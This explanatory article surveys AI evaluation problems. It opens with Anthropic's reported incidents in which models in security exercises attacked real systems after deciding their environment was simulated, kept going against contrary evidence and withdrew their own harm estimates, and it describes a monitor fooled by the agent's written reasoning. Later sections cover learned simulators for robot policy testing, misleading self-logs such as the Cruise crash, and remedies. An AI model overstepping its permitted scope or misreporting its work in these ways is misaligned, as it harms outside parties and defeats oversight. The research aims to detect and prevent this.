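The internal model offers a fairer comparison because it was testing whether the internet was real, and even matched a certificate authority against a published fingerprint. It read 31% of this evidence as pointing to real systems and 66% as pointing to a separate copy. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, which is the perfect copy from the example.

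Mythos 5 also became more confident that its environment was simulated as evidence to the contrary grew. The researchers stopped the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, about 15% did. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the simulation. It read contrary evidence as confirmation, as a robot did when doors in the wrong corridor seemed to confirm its false match. Language models in AutumnBench also kept rules after new frames contradicted them.

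But belief alone doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real environment made it acknowledge more often that the target might be real, in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, as before. It gave up its original route only when an output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

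The table shows what each model concluded and what stopped it in every replay.

| Model | Conclusion about the targets | Original run | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued | An operator's note prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Continued | An explicit statement that the host was real (original route only) |
| Internal model | Simulated, and later real | Stopped | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real |

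Opus 4.7 judged correctly whether its environment was real but was wrong about whether it had permission. It acted against the target in 69% of replays, and a registration record showing a long-established business hardly changed this, lowering it to 67%. A banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly limited to reading.

These experiments have limits. Each replay begins with a record that already contains the model's earlier steps, which may make it more likely to continue. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed. Another limit is that other language models graded most of the results.

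Anthropic made these findings about its own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is separate from that investigation. It assesses Anthropic's August risk report and relies on that report alone.

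### Reasonable belief and faulty conduct

The models had a fair case for their belief, at least at first. The people running the tests had told them that nothing was connected to the internet, and security exercises often contain realistic details. Anthropic wrote in July that the models believed this "arguably reasonably", and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Some of the evidence was also mixed. The internal model found that a well-known public file store was missing and that some replies came back implausibly fast.

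Training may have strengthened the models' prior that they are in a simulation, because many of their training environments were simulated and that conclusion had usually been true. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used it to justify reckless or dishonest actions.

A reasonable starting belief doesn't justify ignoring later evidence. By September, Anthropic described the models' reasoning as biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they weren't. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its answer as private (27% against 13%), so its written reasoning may not be a reliable record of its beliefs. Tools that translate the network's internal activity into words found signs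 of "real" in 19% of the actions where it wrote "simulated", but such tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

The models' conduct can be faulted without settling what they believed. If an attack on a real system does 1,000 times as much harm as solving the exercise does good, the expected harm outweighs the benefit once the probability that the system is real passes about 0.1%. The agent in the example starts at 1%. It should act only on systems it has good reason to think are in scope, and ask or stop when it reaches any others. The prompts made this harder by not listing which systems were in scope. Still, when Mythos 5 estimated the chance of real harm (at 10%, for example) and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it withdrew the estimate instead.

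A separate incident supports this criticism. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models access to the open internet for a security test in July, according to its *Incident Report*, so a faulty connection can't explain what happened. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent judged that it was probably "actually in 2026" and that GitHub, where programmers share code, was real. It still mistook the developers it targeted for part of the test.

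Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 carried on even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. These replays are closer to a controlled comparison than the July incidents because every model started from the same record, although Mythos 5 had written it.

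A monitor can mistake a real environment for a simulation, just as the model it watches can. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record. The monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

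### Recognising a test as a test

Researchers have paid more attention to the reverse judgement, that the environment is a test, which they call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. METR (2026) raised this concern about Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

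The usual measure of test detection is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, with 0.5 being chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine frontier models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* adds current safety tests and more varied examples of real use. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined, a simple probe of the model's internal activations also separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

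These scores show that a model can tell one set of transcripts from another, but not how. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment, using records of AISI's own staff doing ordinary work with Claude Code, a programming agent. Better environments can remove environment cues, but task cues may be unavoidable because nobody is likely to have given a model certain high-stakes tasks outside a test.

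AUROC also doesn't account for how common tests are. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. If 1% of its tasks are tests, only about 8% of the tasks it identifies as tests are actually tests.

A model that can spot a test may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and its conclusion may not change what it does. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to spot tests. To find out whether behaviour changes, researchers have to keep the task the same, alter the cues that suggest a test and compare the model's actions, as Anthropic did in its replays.

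In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models were right that they were in a test but wrongly inferred that every system they could reach was part of it. A high score for evaluation awareness would not have revealed that mistake, and the usual tests before release did not reveal it either. In Mythos 5's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

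Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the systems it is permitted to use. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably inflated, because the program running the exercise is designed to provoke such actions. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took them only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the exercise can't show whether they would have done the same on real systems.

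## Testing robot policies inside a learned simulator

Anthropic could replay its agents' decisions many times because the agents worked entirely in software. A robot arm has to repeat its task physically, and somebody has to reset the objects after each attempt. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of one robot policy, OpenVLA. Simulators with hand-written physics take less work to run, but engineers have to model every object, and cloth and liquids are hard to get right. Researchers have therefore begun to test policies inside learned simulators, which are the same kind of video model that others use for training policies.

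### One simulated trial

A trial in a learned simulator has five steps:

1. The tester supplies a starting image and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
2. The policy outputs its next movements.
3. The video model generates what the robot's cameras would show after those movements.
4. The policy receives the generated images, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until time runs out.
5. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

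Errors can enter at every step. A starting image doesn't show whether a cup is full or a drawer is stuck, so the video model has to fill in those details. The image may also be artificial. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) edit a photograph from the robot's overhead camera to add an object, then use a second model to generate the matching views from the other three cameras.

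The policy is the same network that would control the real robot, but its inputs differ. Besides images, it often needs the positions of the robot's joints. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates these by adding up the joint speeds that the policy commands. This assumes that the arm always moves as commanded. A real arm pressing against a table would stall, but the calculated positions would keep changing as if the arm had passed through the table.

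The video model may then fail to follow the commands. Ma and colleagues compared several ways of supplying commands to one model and scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. With no commands, the model scored 0.158. Supplying them through cross-attention, a common method, raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing them as a map aligned with the image raised it to 0.353.

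Contact with objects causes the most visible errors. Jeon and colleagues found that scenes were usually stable until the robot touched something, after which the object might fall apart or change shape. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), which describes a system later renamed WorldGym, includes an example in which an orange disappears. The researchers suggest that too few frames of the training data show contact.

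These errors accumulate with repetition. When Ma and colleagues generated 40 seconds of video in successive pieces, the squared pixel error of one model, SVD, was about five times as large in the last eight seconds as in the first eight. Another model, Wan 2.1, had a much lower error throughout when it kept the first frame and a summary of earlier ones in memory.

Training a video model to cope with its own errors can make it worse at following actions. The model has to train on flawed frames to learn to continue from them, but in a frame it generated, a cup may have drifted two centimetres from its recorded position, so the recorded movement no longer leads to the recorded result. Jeon and colleagues use frames that the model has partly cleaned up itself in some training steps, and real frames with added noise in others. Leaving out either kind made the video worse, and leaving out the real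 frames had the larger effect.

Finally, the judge can be wrong. Quevedo and colleagues checked GPT-4o on recordings with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of the successes in a physics simulator and 81% of those on a real robot, and it rarely mistook a failure for a success. Generated videos seem harder to judge. Jeon and colleagues found that, in about 100 of them, GPT-4o scored the robot about one point higher than people did on a 0-to-5 scale. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed.

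The scoring procedure may add to this leniency. GPT-4o scores each half of a 30-second video separately, and the higher score counts. If it wrongly scored 5% of halves as successes, and these errors were independent, nearly 10% of videos would be wrongly counted as successes. A robot that put the banana in the bowl and later knocked it out could also receive full marks.

### What researchers have compared

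These tests are useful to the extent that their results match how the same policies perform outside the simulator. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a small video model for each task on about 600 recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. Jeon and colleagues instead trained one model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. They started their trials from photographs taken for RoboArena, a benchmark in which many laboratories test policies on real robots.

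| Study | Policies | Tasks | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | OpenVLA and three noisier versions | Four groups | The LIBERO physics simulator |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Eight versions of one policy | Five | More than 1,600 real trials |
| Wang and colleagues | Four types, at several stages of training | Four | Real trials from 20 starting positions per task |
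| Jeon and colleagues | Eight | Varied, with 4,186 generated trials | RoboArena's leaderboard |
| Ma and colleagues | Several versions of GigaBrain | Eight | Matching real recordings |

The first four studies all report that the simulator ranked policies well. Choromanski and colleagues found that simulated success rates were lower than the real ones but rose with them. Wang and colleagues found slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality on three of the four tasks. In both cases the simulator could help a developer choose between policies, but its success rate would be a poor estimate of the robot's real success rate.

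### Ranking, success rates and individual failures

A simple model shows how a simulator can rank policies perfectly while getting their success rates wrong. Let $p$ be a policy's real success rate. Suppose that the simulator turns a share $m$ of real successes into failures and a share $f$ of real failures into successes. The simulated success rate is then

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + (1-m-f)\,p.$$

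If $m$ and $f$ are the same for every policy, the score is a linear function of the real success rate. With $m = 0.4$ and $f = 0.1$, policies that really succeed 80%, 60% and 20% of the time score 50%, 40% and 20%. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, yet the best policy appears to fail half the time. A developer who knew the linear function could correct the scores, but would need real trials to find it.

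Predicting which trials fail is harder still. For 100 trials of the best policy, the same simulator would give these results.

| | Simulator shows success | Simulator shows failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot really succeeds | 48 | 32 |
| Robot really fails | 2 | 18 |

Only 18 of the 50 simulated failures match real ones. An engineer who studied videos of the simulated failures to find out what was wrong with the policy would spend most of the time on the simulator's faults. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a real robot doesn't always do the same thing twice. If its failures were purely random, two real runs would agree in only 68% of trials. Repeating some real trials shows how much agreement is possible.

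Choromanski and colleagues measure ranking with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy $i$, they look for the policy $j$ that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and whose real success rate $R_j$ differs most from $R_i$. They then average these differences over all $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,].$$

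The last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time and the simulator gives them 50%, 30% and 35%. It swaps the last two, which differ by only 5 points, so the violation is $(0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.03$. The small penalty is sensible, since confusing two similar policies does little harm. But the measure doesn't reflect that every simulated success rate is at least 20 points too low.

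Ma and colleagues come closest to testing individual outcomes. They joined 324,000 short generated segments, mostly from entries to a public competition, into complete trials of 20 to 30 segments each. People then compared each trial with a real recording. A trial with the right outcome received 3 points if the video was also good and 2 if it wasn't, while one with the wrong outcome received 1 or 0.

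This score combines whether the outcome was right with how good the video looked. An average of 2 could mean that every outcome was right and every video poor, or that a third of the outcomes were wrong and the rest had excellent video. In the paper, visual fidelity is the best predictor of the score, with an average correlation of 0.78, but part of that correlation is built in because the people scoring the videos awarded points for visual quality.

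They also found that background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the score, a more useful finding for someone choosing a simulator. A model that ignores the robot's commands and generates a still picture is useless for testing, even though its background is perfectly stable.

### How much does a correlation of 0.989 show?

Jeon and colleagues report the highest correlation in these comparisons, 0.989, using a 0-to-5 score that gives partial credit. A robot that reaches the right object receives 3 points if the generated object falls apart on contact and 4 if it falls apart later in the handling, so that the simulator's error doesn't count entirely against the policy. The correlation was lower with a plain success rate, and also with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

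Eight policies are few, so each of these figures is uncertain. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ policies is Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

followed by converting both ends back into correlations. The table gives the resulting 95% intervals in brackets.

| What the judge reports | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
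|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 5 | 0.989 (0.94–0.998) | 0.944 (0.71–0.99) |
| Success or failure | 0.901 (0.54–0.98) | 0.876 (0.45–0.98) |

With six policies, even a correlation of 0.983 would have an interval from 0.85 to 0.998. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the policies are an independent sample from a larger population, but developers often test several versions of the same policy.

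The correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates vary. Suppose that, after any straight-line correction, a simulator's success rates are typically wrong by 5 points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation is about 0.98. If their standard deviation is 5 points, it falls to about 0.71. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a policy is in the second situation, even if the simulator's published correlation comes from the first.

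Results from real trials are also imprecise because the number of trials is limited. A policy that succeeds half the time could easily score 11 percentage points too high or too low in 80 real trials, and 22 points in 20 trials. If the real trials can't establish which of two policies is better, they can't be used to check whether the simulator ranks them correctly.

### Imagined success

The straight-line model assumes that the simulator makes the same kinds of mistake for every policy. Quevedo and colleagues provide evidence against this. They had used OpenVLA to collect some of their video model's training data, so that data included OpenVLA's movements. They tested OpenVLA both unchanged and with random noise added to its movements. The first row of the table is the plain average of the four groups of tasks.

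| Version of OpenVLA | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the video model correctly ranks the three noisy versions, and the four groups of tasks for the original policy. But it also ranks a policy that almost always fails above one that succeeds two times in three. The 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal may be due to chance. It is much harder to explain by chance why a gap of more than 50 points disappeared.

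The rate of false successes also varies with the policy. At the highest noise level, the policy always fails in LIBERO, and the video model turned 12% of those failures into successes. At the lowest noise level, the policy's success rate is 0.09 in LIBERO and 0.50 in the video model, so the model must have turned at least 45% of failures into successes. Perhaps a less noisy arm more often gets close enough to an object for the model to complete the grasp.

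One likely cause is that robot recordings mostly show successes, with few examples of a gripper closing a centimetre too far to the left and missing the cup. A model trained on these recordings can predict that the cup will rise whenever the gripper closes near it and usually be right, just as the driving model was usually right despite ignoring the brake pedal.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, try to teach a video model about failure without recording any failures. They alter the movements from a successful recording, for example by closing the gripper too late or shifting the arm. The model generates several videos of each altered movement, and training reinforces the ones that score well on two measures. One is whether the robot in the video follows the altered movement, and the other is whether contact and motion look physically possible.

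This should discourage the model from moving the arm to where a successful robot would have put it. But a video can follow the commands and obey physics and still show the wrong outcome. If the gripper closes a centimetre off centre, the cup could plausibly slip, tip over or stay in the grip, and only a real attempt shows which happens with that cup. Ma and colleagues used the more expensive method of recording policies as they succeeded and failed, and these recordings make up about half of their benchmark.

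### Policies the simulator has not met

A simulator that ranked the old policies perfectly can therefore give a new one a misleading score, and the earlier correlation would not reveal the error. Suppose the developer adds a fourth policy to the three above. It grips cups by the rim and really succeeds 20% of the time. The video model was trained on few rim grips and usually shows them holding, so for this policy $m$ is 0.1 and $f$ is 0.6. Its simulated success rate is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 66\%$, well above the 50% simulated rate of the policy that really succeeds 80% of the time.

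The risk is greater if the policy was trained in the same simulator, because training favours behaviour that the simulator scores too highly, as may have happened in WoVR. The simulator's error then affects both the policy's behaviour and its score, so it is a shared error, like the wrong wheel radius.

Wang and colleagues used their simulator to train some policies and test others. For training, people controlled a simulated arm to produce demonstrations for the policies to learn from. Averaged over four real tasks and one in a physics simulator, one type of policy scored 87.9% after training on 100 simulated demonstrations and 90.3% after training on 100 real ones. Another type, $\pi_{0.5}$, did noticeably worse with simulated demonstrations (73.1% against 88.8%). These tests took place outside the learned simulator, so its errors can't have inflated the scores. To compare simulated scores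 with real ones, the researchers used policies trained on real data and took all the starting positions from the simulator's training distribution. The scores agreed well, but that doesn't show whether simulated scores would be accurate for a policy trained inside the simulator.

Testing a policy in a second simulator helps if the two simulators make different errors. They may not, because many developers start from the same pretrained models. For instance, RoboWorld and GigaWorld-1 both build on the Wan video models.

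### Scenes that nobody has built

Learned simulators are especially attractive for testing situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. Choromanski and colleagues edited scenes to change the background, add soft toys as distractions or give the robot an unfamiliar object to handle, then recreated those scenes with real props. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with so few conditions its 95% interval includes zero, so the correct order is the more useful result.

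They also searched for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. Both behaviours appeared again when the researchers staged the scenes with real props. This use of a simulator doesn't require accurate success rates, because a false alarm takes only time to check. Finding no unsafe behaviour would be much weaker evidence, since the simulator may have wrongly predicted a safe outcome. Developers of self-driving cars are also interested in rare dangers, and Choromanski and colleagues point to GAIA-3, a world model from the driving company Wayve that is similarly used to evaluate safety with edited scenes.

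Jeon and colleagues moved further from their data by editing their starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an underwater station, then running the eight policies in the simulator from those images. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody tested the robots in a mine. If a mine's dust and darkness changed which policy was best, an accurate simulator's scores would have correlated less with the leaderboard. The result shows that changing the background hardly altered the simulator's ranking, which could be because the policies are robust or because the video model still behaves as it does in an ordinary room.

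### Adding a few real trials

To correct a simulated success rate, a developer can run many trials in the simulator, repeat a few of them on the robot from the same starting positions, and add the average difference in results (real minus simulated) to the simulated rate. If the repeated trials are chosen at random, this removes the simulator's average bias for that policy, including any tendency to show successes that would not happen on the robot.

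The number of real trials this saves depends on how often the simulated and real results agree on individual trials. In the earlier table, the real result was better than the simulated one in 32 trials out of 100 and worse in 2. The average difference is 0.30 and its variance is $0.34 - 0.30^2 = 0.25$. Counting successes in real trials alone has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so the correction would need more real trials than ignoring the simulator. Giving the simulated results less weight would help, but only slightly. If the simulator instead misreported 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the variance would fall to about 0.05, and the developer would need less than a third as many real trials as counting alone requires. The first simulator ranks policies perfectly as long as its error rates stay the same, but it barely helps measure any one policy's success rate.

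## When the system under test supplies the map

Real trials can correct a learned simulator only if somebody knows how each trial ended. The cheapest source of that information is the robot's own log, and for a fleet of vehicles spread across a city it may be the only source that covers every trip. But the log records the surroundings as the robot's software represented them, so a tester who relies on it is judging the robot's behaviour against the robot's own map.

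Suppose a self-driving vehicle meets 10,000 hazards. It fails to register 5% of them and hits all of those. It also hits 1% of the hazards it does register.

| | Hazards | Collisions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Not registered | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 595 | 5.95% |

The log contains only the first row, so it shows a failure rate of 1%. The true rate is

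$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595.$$

(This assumes that when the vehicle hits something it never registered, it doesn't notice, or puts the bump down to a pothole.)

More driving doesn't correct the logged failure rate. After a million hazards, its 95% interval runs from 0.98% to 1.02%, which is narrow but far below the true rate. The log can also rank vehicles wrongly. A second vehicle that fails to detect only 1% of hazards and hits 2% of the rest has a true failure rate of 2.98%, half that of the first, but its logged rate is twice as high.

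An update that makes the vehicle detect fewer hazards can even make its log look better. Suppose all 95 logged collisions involve faint objects that the vehicle detects only at the last moment, and an update meant to reduce false alarms stops it from detecting them at all. The vehicle still hits 595 hazards, but its log now shows no collisions.

### Three causes of a misleading log

The missing 500 collisions could have three different causes, and the log looks the same in each case.

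One is a shared error, in which the fault that causes the collision also keeps it out of the log. If the vehicle's cameras can't detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, the vehicle doesn't brake, and its log shows no pedestrian. The robot that stopped short because of a wrong wheel radius had the same kind of error.

A limited record is different because the sensors may have captured the hazard. The vehicle can't store everything, so its software might save only the ten seconds around each event it classifies as important. If it wrongly classifies an event as unimportant, it discards the evidence. Saving more data would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if the camera never picked up the pedestrian.

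In a deliberate misreport, the system has the correct information and reports something else. A simple obstacle detector can't do this, but a language-model agent that writes a summary of its own work could, and so could the company that passes on the log.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and braked to a stop with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again and dragged her roughly 6 metres. Cruise commissioned an analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and published it with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

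The car detected the impact but got its location wrong. Its software infers where something has hit the car from where it was tracking nearby objects just before. The pedestrian was on the ground, and the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop, but after this one it tried to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't classify the spot as a place to stop.

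The car had the wrong position for the pedestrian. That error determined both what the car did and how it classified the collision, so a tester who compared the two would have found them consistent. According to Exponent, recognising the pedestrian more reliably wouldn't have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software treats anything that isn't a vehicle as a person.

A side camera had better information. It showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track them. The car stopped because of a much cruder measurement. Its left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels, which put the car into a fault mode, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car could otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres, and argues that it shouldn't have "forgotten"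 a pedestrian it had tracked until another vehicle hit her a few feet away. If the software had kept a probability distribution over her possible positions, it would have assigned some probability to her being under the car.

The first records were limited too. Within seconds, the car sent Cruise's remote staff a three-second video that showed only the collision. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars* quotes an entry about a 14-second video, uploaded within three minutes, that also left out the dragging.

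It is less clear whether anyone deliberately misreported the accident. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company didn't mention it when it briefed regulators. It relied on a full 45-second video to show this, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, interviewed Cruise's staff but not the regulators. It found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead, which Cruise emphasised when it released the findings.

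Exponent also depended on Cruise for its data, and wrote that it couldn't guarantee the data were accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school centre that studies technology policy, describes Exponent as "known for working with defendants". Still, Exponent was able to contradict the car's classification because the car had stored its raw camera images as well as its interpretation of them.

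Cruise stated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. That amounts to a replay check on one recorded case. Cruise also estimated, from past driving data and simulations, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. The report doesn't describe how Cruise searched the past data for collisions. If its engineers relied on the software's own labels, they could have missed collisions that the software had mislabelled.

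### Testing the remedies

**Independent sensors.** An imperfect roadside camera can still expose the vehicle's blind spot. Suppose the camera registers 90% of the 10,000 hazards, and its misses are unrelated to the vehicle's. Of the 9,000 hazards it registers, the vehicle missed 450, so the tester correctly concludes that the vehicle misses 5%. But if fog affects both, the camera might register only 100 of the 500 hazards that the vehicle missed, along with 8,900 of the others. The collision rate among the hazards it registered would then be 2.1%, still far below the true 5.95%. The second sensor's accuracy therefore matters less than whether it fails in the same situations as the first. The Cruise car's wheel sensors were useless for finding a pedestrian, but the lidar's obstructed view didn't affect them.

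**Withheld observations.** An evaluator can reserve one of the vehicle's sensors for checking and withhold its data from the driving software. The software can't have fitted its account to data it never received. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is a server log that the agent can't read, which the evaluator compares with the agent's summary. Unlike a roadside camera, the withheld sensor goes wherever the vehicle goes, but it observes only the places the vehicle chose to visit. It may also share a blind spot with the other sensors, as a second lidar at the same height on the Cruise car might have done. Withholding the data leaves the vehicle with less information for driving.

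**Trials chosen by the evaluator.** If the evaluator places 300 dummies in the road and fits each with a contact sensor, the vehicle should hit about 18, whereas the estimate from its log would be 3. With a true rate of 5.95%, the chance of 3 or fewer hits is below 1 in 10,000. The test works because the evaluator knows how many hazards there were, but the result applies only to hazards like the dummies. Cruise's software fault affected pedestrians low on the ground, so a test with standing dummies could have missed it. A system that recognises staged trials could also behave better in them.

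The vehicle could state the probability of a collision for each stretch of road before entering it, and the evaluator could keep a copy. This prevents the vehicle from reinterpreting events afterwards, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took signs of a real network for parts of a simulation. The predictions have to cover every stretch, not just every hazard, because the vehicle makes no prediction about a hazard it hasn't registered. Suppose it misses and hits a hazard on each of 500 stretches, having given each a 0.1% probability of a collision. Its predictions add up to half a collision, but it has 500. Comparing the two totals exposes the error only if somebody else records the collisions, because the vehicle's own log shows none.

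**A second model trained on other data** will find 475 of the 500 in the same recordings if it misses a different 5% of hazards. If neither model's training data included many people lying on the ground, the second model might find only 50. It can't find anything in recordings that the vehicle deleted. It also needs the raw data, not the first system's description of them. Anthropic's monitor, for example, flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning.

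| Remedy | Shared error | Limited record | Deliberate misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | Works if it fails in different conditions | Works within the sensor's view | Works if the system can't alter the data |
| Withheld observations | Works if they have different blind spots | Covers only places the system visited | Works if the system can't guess them |
| Trials chosen by the evaluator | Works for the hazards tried | Works | Works unless the system recognises the trials |
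| Predictions recorded beforehand | Needs an independent outcome | Needs an independent outcome | Prevents later revision only |
| Second model | Works if it has different blind spots | Fails if it reads the same record | Works if it reads the raw data |

Having the evaluator choose the trials and measure their outcomes comes closest to addressing all three causes. It is also usually the most expensive remedy, and for some hazards the trials can't be run safely.

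### Inferring a world model from choices

An evaluator can also ignore what a system reports and infer what it knows from what it does. In 2025, four researchers at Google DeepMind proved that this is possible in principle for any sufficiently capable agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal,

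$$P(\text{success}) \ \ge\ (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible policy}),$$

where $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate.

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely a robot's "forward" command is to get it up a wet ramp, and the true probability is 0.7. The evaluator tells the robot either to press button A and then succeed at most $k$ times in ten attempts at the ramp, or to press button B and then succeed more than $k$ times. Because the robot must press a button before its first attempt, its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

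| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The best choice switches from B to A at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 0.7. A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. With $\delta = 0.5$, it can choose the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch anywhere from $k = 6$ to $k = 8$, giving an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8.

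By repeating this for every state and action, the evaluator can reconstruct the whole transition function. If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat P$ its estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.092 if $\delta = 0.5$. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

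The bound is much weaker for rare events. If $P = 0.001$, a perfect agent with $n = 101$ could have an error of 0.0045, so its choices might be consistent with an event that never happens. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the true probability would take goals with about 200,000 sub-goals. This seriously limits the bound's use for safety, since the hazards evaluators most want to know about are often rare.

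The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes permanent damage. If the warehouse robot falls off the loading dock and breaks, it can't make the remaining attempts. Someone also has to establish that the agent is competent, which requires measuring its successes without relying on its own reports.

The competence assumption may be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

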